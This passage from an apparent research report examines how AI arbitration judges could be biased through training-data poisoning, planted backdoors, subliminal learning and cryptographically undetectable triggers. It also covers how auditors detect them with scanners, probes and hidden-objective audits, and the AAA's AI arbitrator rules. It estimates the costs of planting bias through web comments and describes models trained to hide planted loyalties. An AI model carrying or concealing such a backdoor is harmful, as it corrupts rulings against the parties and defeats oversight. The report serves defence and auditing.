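Basu and Chakraborty had the model extract the relevant facts and a fixed program apply a rule to them, so the model no longer made the final decision. Seven of nine models then changed fewer decisions, and one stopped changing any. But GPT-5.2's rate of changed decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. This method suits a dispute about whether a delivery was late better than one about whether a party behaved reasonably.

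Running each case in both orders to correct for order bias can lower a judge's accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, it made all the models 4 to 13 points less accurate on a test where one answer was clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts.

None of these experiments used a poisoned judge. A warning about authority might weaken a planted trust in experts, but there is no particular reason to expect it to disable a trigger that the warning's writer doesn't know about.

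### Innate or planted

Nobody can tell from a model's rulings, however many there are, whether someone planted its bias. Comparing models gives only hints. If several models favour the same insurer, they may have learned that preference from the same honest news coverage or from the same planted text. If only one does, the cause may be poisoning or an ordinary change by the developer, which is probably what happened with the new version of Claude in the Kleros test.

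A biased ruling does the losing customer the same harm whether or not someone planted the bias. An arbitration body can reject a judge for favouring one party without proving that anybody intended it. The origin of the bias matters more for what happens next, because an adversary who planted one bias may have planted others, and the text that caused it may still be online when the developer trains the next model.

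### Phrases the auditor never tries

If a judge handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a single failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 0.1% of cases of that kind. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The limit applies only to cases like the ones tested. If the trigger is a stock phrase in one insurer's policy and the auditor wrote the test cases with a generic policy, the phrase never appears, and running three million such cases instead of 3,000 would not help.

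Knowing whom a planted loyalty favours helps an auditor detect it, but the auditor can still miss it. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, a fixed set of test prompts never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, and even then the best method exposed it only 17% of the time.

An arbitration body has an advantage over those auditors because it knows which parties appear before it often and already has their papers. It can build test cases from their real names, their contracts and the usual style of their lawyers' submissions. Each case should be run in four versions, pairing the party's own name or another name with the party's own wording or neutral wording. If the party does better only with its own wording, whichever name is used, the trigger may be in the contract.

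Rewording can also change a contract's meaning, so a different ruling may be correct. A lawyer who doesn't know the test's purpose should confirm that both versions give the parties the same rights. The auditor should also reword other companies' contracts to the same extent, because any rewording will change some rulings.

A strong backdoor would be easy to find this way. Suppose it decides half the cases regardless of the merits, which is about how often the strongest backdoor in the command-line experiment worked on a single attempt. If chance changes another tenth of the rulings, about 45 cases would be enough to detect it. The auditor could then restore the original wording to half of the clauses at a time and see which half brings the bias back. If the trigger is a single phrase, eight rounds would be enough to find its clause among 200.

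The insurer can defeat this test by leaving the phrase out of its contracts until the audit is over. Repeating the test on a sample of recent case files would catch that, but only after the judge has decided some cases. The auditor needs access to the training data or the weights to look for a trigger that nobody has used yet.

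## Inspecting the training data and the weights

An arbitration body that wants to examine more than an AI judge's rulings can ask for the training data, the developer's record of how it trained the model, or the weights. It will rarely get all three. Models such as Llama come with their weights but not their training data, and most leading commercial models come with neither unless the developer agrees to an audit.

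### Where the text came from

An auditor with the training data should first check where each document came from. A useful record gives the document's web address, the time of capture and a hash. The hash alone is not enough, because Poison Fountain writes new text for every request and nobody can compile a list of its output to search for. Zhang and colleagues could trace that text only through Common Crawl's records of addresses and times.

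Such a record is most useful after someone discovers tampering. If a planted website is exposed two years from now, the arbitration body can look up which versions of its judge trained on that site and reopen the cases those versions decided.

Lists of known bad sites help less, because they can miss sites that their compilers don't know about. Reddit posts had disclosed all three poisoning addresses that Zhang's team found in Common Crawl. But the team also found 4,353 distinct documents there from two sites that the posts hadn't mentioned, both run by the developer of another crawler trap. That was nearly eight times as many as from the three disclosed addresses. The people behind these sites were campaigning openly against AI companies, and an insurer would be far more discreet.

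Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages, none of which they tested:

- Remove user comments before training, or filter them separately from the page they appear on.
- Give less weight to pages with forms that anyone can use without an account.
- Compare snapshots of the same page over time, and treat comments that appear between two crawls as riskier.

The first change would block most of the cheap route described earlier, in which about 6,300 comments get 250 documents into the training data, but it would also remove honest comments, some of which are good training text. Comparing snapshots would remove fewer honest comments, though still some, since they are new at some point too. It would also catch fewer planted comments, because it would miss any that were already in the first snapshot. None of the three changes would stop state newspapers or cloned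 encyclopedias, where the planted text is the page itself.

### Searching for the parties

A developer who filters for poison has to catch nearly all of it, as Hu and colleagues point out about their own attack. Their poisoned documents were written in ordinary prose, which gave filters little to recognise. A filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents would leave 5,000, and Hu and colleagues still saw a faint effect with 2,500. If the same filter wrongly removed one clean document in a thousand, it would discard 10 million from a training set of 10 billion.

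Auditing a judge is easier, because the auditor knows which parties to look for and needs to find only a few of the planted documents to raise the alarm. Searching is fast once the training data has been indexed. The index in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) can count any phrase across trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second.

The auditor could search the training data for stock phrases from each frequent party's contracts. A phrase from an insurer's policy should turn up in copies of the policy, court rulings and complaints. If it also turns up in 250 comments under recipes, somebody has probably planted it there. The auditor could also search for praise of the party or criticism of its opponents, especially where the same claims appear within a few weeks on sites unrelated to insurance. Nobody seems to have tested how well such searches find poisoned documents. They would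 work badly for a party as famous as Boeing, because millions of honest pages mention it.

Checking whether the text is true is harder. Quality filters mainly assess form, so fluent falsehoods get through, and language models don't yet catch them reliably. Zhang's team tested six models on finding the errors that three people had marked in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the models and the people ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the people themselves. Newer models may do better, but checking for errors would still miss a comment that calls an insurer fair and prompt, because it contains none.

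### Poison that doesn't mention its target

Searching the training data for a trigger fails if the trigger isn't there. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this can happen. They chose a secret prompt and response at random, then used a program to produce other text that would change a model's weights in a similar direction as training on that pair would. They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The models learned to associate the response with the prompt, though neither had appeared in training, and did as well as clean models on benchmarks.

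The researchers wanted to help owners of datasets prove that a developer had used their data, and their test is better suited to that than to measuring an attack on a judge. They counted a secret token as learned if it was among the model's 20 likeliest next tokens, out of about 49,000. A token would rank that high by chance only 0.04% of the time, so this is excellent evidence of poisoning, but a token ranked twentieth will rarely decide a case. The researchers also needed to know the model's design and how it splits text into tokens. They put their text directly into the training set without any filtering, and they tested the models before any post-training. An insurer posting comments would have none of these advantages. Still, an auditor who searches for poisoning and finds none can't conclude that the model wasn't poisoned.

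Text written by another model can carry a bias that is even harder to detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

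Later studies disagree about how robust this is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes a version that survived when a different model paraphrased every example, and that also passed between different models.

An arbitration body might have a model summarise old case files and then train its judge on the summaries. If that model favours an insurer, the judge might pick up the preference even from summaries that never mention the insurer. Nobody has tested this with verdicts. But reading the summaries wouldn't reveal the problem, so the body should record which model wrote each training example, and preferably use one that isn't related to the judge.

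### Proving which data produced the weights

All of this assumes that the auditor sees the real training data. A dishonest developer, or an employee acting alone, could hand over a clean dataset and train on a different one.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's record of the training data. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, and gives the auditor these copies with the data and code. The auditor reruns some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. Another check takes less computation. Models fit the text they have just seen unusually well, so each saved copy should do best on the text that the record lists immediately before it.

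If a share s of the intervals contains unlisted text and the auditor reruns k of them at random, the chance of rerunning at least one of those is

1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose training has 1,000 intervals and the auditor reruns ten at random. If somebody scattered 250 unlisted documents over 250 intervals, the auditor has a 94% chance of rerunning at least one of those intervals. The chance falls to 1% if all 250 documents are in one interval. Even when the documents are scattered, the chance of detecting them is below 94%, because graphics chips don't reproduce a calculation exactly. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a single extra document may not change the result by more than that.

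Rerunning ten of a thousand training intervals takes about 1% of the original computing, or $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, the thousand saved copies fill 140 terabytes, and storing the extra information needed to resume training would multiply that. Developers would probably object more to showing an outsider their data and code than to the computing and storage.

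A cryptographic proof could avoid the disclosure, but producing one is currently far too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and a language model used as a judge would have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights.

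These proofs do little against poison from the web, because an honest developer won't know the pages are poisoned and will list them with all the others. The proofs are worth the effort mainly when the body distrusts the developer or its staff.

### What the weights can reveal

An auditor with the weights can run the model as often as needed and examine its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Two studies tested ways to find triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft, and *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for comparing methods. Two others, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tested whether investigators could find a hidden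 aim or habit.

| Test | What the auditor had | Successes | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner, triggers with a fixed response | Weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models | None in 13 clean models |
| *ToxScreen*, trying out single tokens | Weights, the feared behaviour, and a list that included the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Many harmless tokens also scored high |
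| Anthropic's exercise | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | No clean model in the test |
| Anthropic's exercise | Queries only | 0 of 1 team | No clean model in the test |
| *AuditBench*, ordinary chat | Queries only | 35.5% of attempts | All 56 models had a planted behaviour |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | Queries, including unformatted text | 58.0% of attempts | All 56 models had a planted behaviour |

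The rates aren't comparable with one another, because the auditors were looking for different things and started with different amounts of help.

### Probes that recognise a backdoor at work

The first encouraging result came from Anthropic in 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe, a simple formula that scores each input based on the model's activations. They tested it on the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. Matsuoka reports that the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered input above a random normal one, was over 99%. The probe worked even when the researchers built it from general pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger.

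Bullwinkel and colleagues object that the auditor still needs prompts that set off the backdoor. The two accounts are compatible, because an auditor can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a judge in use than to approving one beforehand. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 cases, it would raise 200 false alarms, but these should be spread across the parties. A cluster of alarms in one insurer's cases would be a good reason to investigate.

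Matsuoka warns that a probe may fail on another family of models, or against an adversary who trains the model to evade it. Someone who can only post text on the web can't train the model to do that. It is also unclear whether a subtle preference for one party would look like the crude misbehaviour in Anthropic's models.

An auditor who finds the activations that respond to a trigger may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with known triggers that switch the language to French or German. Patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the patterns that detected the trigger did not control the switch.

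### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger before anyone uses it. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these repeat training text.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the outputs.
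3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string largely separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Besides the results in the table, the scanner caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate could still be as high as 21%. The test was also less varied than it might seem from the number of models, because the 45 models the researchers poisoned themselves shared just two triggers.

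Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that a developer offers only as a hosted service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

A poisoned judge might be harder to catch than the models the researchers tested. They fine-tuned those models on the backdoor, but a model may recite less of the poison if it was scattered through the pretraining data. The second sign would also be weak in a judge that answers only "yes" or "no", because its output already isn't very random. The last step needs a measure suited to the behaviour. Bullwinkel's team used different measures for fixed responses and insecure code, and an auditor of judges would need another, such as how often a named party wins.

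Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This should help auditors of any kind. An auditor who tests an insurer's contracts, for example, may not need the exact phrase. A backdoor tied to one insurer's wording could also fire on a competitor's similar wording, which would make the backdoor less profitable and easier to notice.

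### Trying out triggers one by one

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. Some of these models label messages "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes them label unsafe messages "safe", so they are the closest thing in this research to a poisoned judge.

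The researchers found the trigger with a simple method. They inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. Three more sophisticated methods, which search mathematically for an effective string, never found the trigger.

But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and those tokens form 576 million pairs, so testing every possible phrase is impractical. An arbitration body can draw up a much shorter list from the parties' papers. For example, a policy of 10,000 words contains only about 10,000 five-word phrases.

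A string can change the ruling without being a planted trigger. In one of the safety classifiers, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe". The researchers propose separating planted triggers from accidental ones by measuring how each string affects the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. This removed most of the false candidates, but they describe a cutoff of 0.70 and report results for 0.80, so the method needs to be tested on new models. The distinction matters less for an arbitration body, since neither kind of trigger should change a ruling.

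*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that an auditor has to know what the adversary wanted. Every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and a search for any unusual response would find them all. This is less of a problem with judges, because the auditor is always looking for a party that wins without deserving to.

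Knowing which party might be targeted matters more. In one group of models, the planted behaviour was hostility towards a named person, triggered only by a mention of that person. When the person came up, the models were hostile in 55% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, and otherwise in at most 3%. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because nobody would find it without suspecting the right name. An arbitration body has a list of the parties' names, so it could test the judge on each one.

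A method that finds only the general topic of a trigger could also be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that found words closely related to a trigger, although none of them set off the backdoor. If a similar method applied to a judge found words related to flood damage exclusions, the auditor would know which clauses to reword first.

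Repairing a model without knowing the trigger is difficult. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components of the network, the share of triggered answers with a planted negative tone fell from 46% to about 26%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to 44%. When they removed 90%, the model did no better than guessing on the test and the negative tone became more common. Matsuoka cites more promising results from a specialised form of retraining, but an arbitration body that suspects its AI judge is biased will usually do better to choose another model.

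### Searching for a hidden objective

A bias may have no trigger. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, one group trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four other teams had up to three days to find the objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not.

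This is the best evidence that access to the data and weights helps, but it comes from one model, and only one team lacked access. The successful teams could also search the training data for documents describing the flaws. Planted praise for an insurer might be just as easy to find if the auditors had the full training data and thought to search for insurers.

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, done without access to the training data. It gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, so the success rates are higher than they would be with a single guess. A stronger investigator might do better.

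Tools that read the models' activations did worse than the best tools that only sent the models text. The activation tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, and made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence from a tool but didn't use it or couldn't separate it from noise. Access to the weights is therefore less useful than one might expect unless the auditor knows how to use them.

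The tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. When the researchers had trained a model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. When they had trained it on examples of the behaviour, the tool helped much less, and it hardly helped at all if they had trained the model more strongly not to confess. If this carries over to judges, an audit is more likely to find a bias that came from web articles than one that a dishonest annotator taught through past rulings.

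### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Audits have a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about an adversary who trains a model and delivers it.

The first concerns auditors who can only submit inputs. The adversary builds in a check for a digital signature, and any input that carries a valid one gets the ruling the adversary wants. Without the secret signing key, finding even one such input is as hard as forging a signature. If secure digital signatures exist, these auditors cannot detect the backdoor in a reasonable time.

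The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of model, an adversary can hide a backdoor from auditors who have the weights and even the training data. The adversary does this by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Telling the backdoored model from an honest one is then as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The theorem doesn't cover large language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptographic backdoor in a language model that auditors can't trigger even with the weights, but the researchers had to write it into the weights directly.

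Neither theorem implies that ordinary poisoning is undetectable, because someone who posts comments can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. A model usually learns a loose association from text, so fragments of a trigger often work and scanners have a chance of finding it. The theorems matter when an arbitration body accepts a finished judge from someone it has reason to distrust. No audit can clear such a judge completely, which is another reason for the body to do its own fine-tuning. If it has to rely on someone else's training, committing to the random numbers in advance, as Choi and colleagues suggest, would at least prevent the tampering described in the second theorem.

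### What researchers have tried on a poisoned judge

Researchers have tested very few of these methods on a poisoned judge. In *BadJudge*, Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of poisoned judges and had a larger model look for scores that didn't match the written reasons. Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers in their safety classifiers, which give a one-word verdict but don't weigh two sides against each other. No one appears to have published results from running Microsoft's scanner, Anthropic's probes or the *AuditBench* tools on a model that decides disputes.

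An arbitration body could afford to test its auditors. It could fine-tune several copies of an open model on past cases, have one team plant a bias in some of them, and ask another team to identify which ones. At roughly $20 of computing per model, as in *BadJudge*, 100 models would cost about $2,000. At least half of the copies should be clean, because the body also needs to know how often its auditors would reject an unbiased judge.

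## Rules for proceedings that an AI decides

No audit can rule out every bias in an AI judge, so whoever runs the proceeding also needs rules that limit the harm from any that remain. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers private arbitration, already has such rules for its AI arbitrator.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to Business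 of Tech (2026), so the AAA depends on OpenAI to keep poisoned data out of pretraining.

"Trained" may not mean that the awards changed the model's weights. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions engineered prompts and retrieval from a defined collection of documents. If the awards reach the model only through prompts and retrieval, an auditor can read exactly what the model was given.

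Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes as follows.

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If the respondent declines but the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary process.
2. The parties file their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can comment on the summaries.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
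4. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, and signs it.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see only the signed award, not the draft or the AI's analysis of the key issues. They therefore can't tell whether the human changed anything.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and rulings 20% to 25% sooner, and attributes these figures to early results. But *The AI Arbitrator* gives the same percentages while reporting no awards, so they probably began as estimates or test results. The percentages also don't measure whether the rulings are right. The AAA says it evaluates the system's reliability and looks for bias, but a party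 deciding whether to consent needs the results of those tests.

The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 list software faults the AAA had fixed and four that remained open. One of the fixed faults could let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another could let the software use the analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. Of the open faults, one could make a summary page wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, and another could leave the arbitrator without the analysis of the key issues. The notes don't mention any effect on an award, but they show that ordinary software faults can disable a safeguard without any adversary.

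### Human review

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the AI's draft. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Arbitrators may defer less, since they have to answer written arguments, but a biased judge's errors would be harder to correct than those wrong suggestions, because the bias mostly changes close cases, where a careful reviewer could accept either outcome.

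The AAA's reviewers also have limited time. The award is due five business days after the parties' comments, and the $2,500 filing cost covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. If the arbitrator charged $400 an hour, even the full $2,500 would pay for about six hours of work.

Another weakness in the rules is that the AI arbitrator selects the human who will review it. The rules don't specify how. If the model makes the choice itself, a planted preference for one party could lead it to pick a reviewer sympathetic to that party. A random draw by an ordinary program would remove this risk at almost no cost.

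An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the AI by having them decide a random tenth of the cases before seeing its draft ruling. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI in 20% of those cases, but change the outcome in only 5% of the cases where they see the draft first. They are then letting through about three quarters of the rulings they would have decided differently. With 1,000 cases a year, the 100 blind decisions would be enough to reveal a gap that large.

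### Written reasons and appeals

The reasons given for a single decision rarely expose a bias. The human judges in Posner and Saran's comparison never mentioned the sympathy that seemed to sway them, and a larger model flagged only a quarter of the poisoned verdicts in *BadJudge*. Somebody who compares a few hundred awards could notice that a judge reads vague exclusions in one insurer's favour far more often than in its competitors' favour. But because the AAA keeps awards confidential, a company with 1,000 cases can study all of its awards while each opponent sees only one, so only the operator can make the comparison on the opponents' behalf.

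The AAA's rules don't provide for an appeal on the merits. A party has ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. US courts can overturn an award for bias, misconduct or excess of powers but generally can't examine the reasoning, law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

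The same article describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a claimant accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court dismissed the claim without ruling on the accusation, because the claim raised no issue of federal law and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 threshold. A $50,000 dispute would also be below the threshold and would have to go to a state court. There the losing party would need evidence about the AI judge's training, but under the AAA's rules it can't call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify.

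A Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls the decision apparently novel and asks how anyone could detect such reliance if there were no obvious error. A&O Shearman's *AI as arbitrator for certain low value construction disputes at AAA ICDR* warns that awards may be harder to enforce where the law assumes that a human exercised independent judgment.

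An operator could let parties appeal to a human who hasn't seen the AI's draft. Rerunning the same model would repeat the bias. But an appeal that anyone can buy may help the side the bias already favors. Suppose a company wins 520 of 1,000 cases and appeals succeed 5% of the time. If the company appeals all 480 losses, it gains 24 cases. If its opponents appeal a tenth of theirs, they win back two or three. The company then gains about two more percentage points, as much as the bias that appeals were supposed to correct. Sending a random sample of cases to appeal at the operator's expense would avoid this.

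### Caps on stakes

A cap on each claim protects well against someone with a single large case or bet, but less well against a repeat player, whose gain depends on the total sum in dispute. With a two-point shift, 1,000 disputes of $50,000 are worth as much to the adversary as 100 disputes of $500,000. An operator worried about repeat players should also limit the total that any one party can put before the same judge in a year. With a limit of $5 million, a two-point shift would gain the party at most $100,000 a year, and its other cases could go to human arbitrators.

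The AAA's rules set no maximum claim, although lawyers describe the system as a tool for low-value cases and its price suits such cases. The AAA plans to extend it to higher-value claims. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA also expects it to eventually cover consumer and employment disputes, many of which involve repeat players. Consent would also protect people less in those disputes if companies put it in standard contracts that few customers read.

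### Random draws and panels

If the operator draws the judge at random from several models after a dispute arises, a party can't choose a favourable model or write a contract to suit it. With five models, one of them poisoned, a two-point shift shrinks to an average of 0.4 points. The draw also makes the process less fair, because honest models differ, as the Kleros test showed, and the outcome of some customers' cases would depend on which model was drawn.

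The Kleros members, writing for Wolters Kluwer, prefer panels of models. They point out that models are so much cheaper than human arbitrators that dozens could hear a case, like the large citizen juries of ancient Athens. They expect the models' individual leanings to average out, but that would happen only if the leanings were independent.

Suppose a case is so close that each of three models favours a company with probability 0.5, and that they vote independently. If poison raises one model's probability to 0.6, the panel's rises to only 0.55, because that vote matters only when the other two split. But if the same text has poisoned all three, the company wins with probability

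3p² − 2p³ = 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ ≈ 0.65

and the panel turns a ten-point bias into one of almost 15 points. With nine models it would be 23 points. A large panel is therefore worse than a single judge when its members share a bias, unless their votes overlap so much that the panel behaves like one model.

Different models make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more among larger and more accurate models, even when the models came from different developers. Kota's three models also tended to fail on the same betting questions.

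Models can make the same errors without having been trained on the same planted text, and nobody appears to have tested whether one batch of such text biases several commercial models. The closest evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, who found that commercial models tend to answer more favourably to China in Chinese than in English, which suggests that text spread widely enough can reach many of them. Fine-tuning data is easier to keep separate, so a panel of models should protect better against a dishonest annotator than against planted text, if different people label the examples for each model.

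A panel can also help detect bias. The operator can let one model decide the case and have the others give non-binding rulings on it. If the deciding model keeps favouring one company where the others don't, somebody should investigate. This comparison would not reveal a bias that all the models share.

### One fixed version or regular updates

Hall's design locks in one model before anyone trades. This protects the judge from text that an adversary plants later, and it keeps an audit valid for as long as the model is in use. An update may invalidate the audit, as the change of Claude versions in the Kleros test showed.

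The drawback is that parties have time to study a fixed judge. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sells them a tool for this, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision. According to the law firm Dechert, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator. The AAA stresses in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that the simulator is a separate tool for planning and settlement. A company could still submit many versions of one dispute to learn which wording gets the best result. An opponent or an outside auditor could use the simulator too, but a company with 1,000 cases has more reason to pay for repeated runs.

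Updates make that knowledge go out of date. They can make the judge more accurate, but they also give planted text another chance to enter the training data. A reasonable compromise is to keep one version for about a year and audit its replacement before switching. The operator must also choose which version decides a pending case. The AAA applies the rules in force on the filing date, but its rules don't mention the model's version. If an operator also chose the model by filing date and announced the switch in advance, a company with many claims could file early or wait to get the version it preferred. Announcing the switch on the day it takes effect would prevent that.

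A rented model is available only while its developer offers it. An operator who wants to control the timing, or to rerun old cases after someone discovers poisoning, needs a copy of the weights.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The category covers systems that assist a decision-maker, so an AI arbitrator still falls within it if a human signs the award. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the outcome, but a system that drafts the award is unlikely to qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers an AI judge that settles bets.

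Anyone who supplies such a system in the EU must document where its training data came from, examine the data for bias, keep logs and report the system's accuracy. The supplier must also enable human overseers to override the system and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

The Act also deals with data poisoning directly. A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, which includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or pretrained components. An arbitration body that builds on another company's model therefore also has to address poison in that model. However, the Act doesn't specify how large a test must be or how much preference shift is tolerable, and suppliers of systems in this category generally assess their own compliance.

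These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them for this category to December 2, 2027. An operator should confirm that this date still holds before relying on it.

California has taken a stricter approach. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) records that on September 30, 2026, the governor signed a law forbidding arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Most California laws take effect on the following January 1. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier draft would have kept the AAA's system out of arbitration based in the state. By July, the AAA was not offering binding awards there. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

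### A worked decision

Suppose an operator is considering an AI judge for 1,000 disputes a year, each worth $50,000, and the same company is a party to all of them. By the earlier formula for expected gain, a two-point shift in the company's favour would be worth

1,000 × $50,000 × 0.02 = $1 million a year

This assumes that the whole sum changes hands in every case, that the bias is certain to work and that nobody discovers it. The two points are also an assumption, since no experiment has shown that anyone can plant such a bias.

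The next table compares that sum with the routes described earlier. The figures are based on four assumptions: that comments cost $1 each, that they reach the training data at the estimated rate, that the effect depends on the number of planted texts rather than their share of the data, and that the measured effects carry over to verdicts. The figures for comments without a trigger are also based on the assumption that a fifth of the cases are close.

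| Route | Cost to the company | Preference shift | Worth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two versions of a model | Staff time | 9 points in the Kleros test | $4.5 million |
| Supplying selected past cases | Staff time | Untested | Unknown |
| Bribing one annotator | Unknown | Untested at that scale | Unknown |
| Comments without a trigger | $260,000 | 0.46 points, possibly noise | $230,000 |
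| Comments that plant a backdoor, 2,500 documents | $63,000 | 0.035 points | $17,500 |
| Comments that plant a backdoor, 500,000 documents | $12.6 million | 25 points | $12.5 million |

On these figures, no tested way of posting comments produces a two-point shift for less than $1 million, though a better technique could change that. The cheap methods work through the choice of model and the examples that train it, both of which the operator controls. The operator itself should therefore choose the model and get the weights or the service directly from the original developer. It should accept the company's old files only as a complete set from a fixed period.

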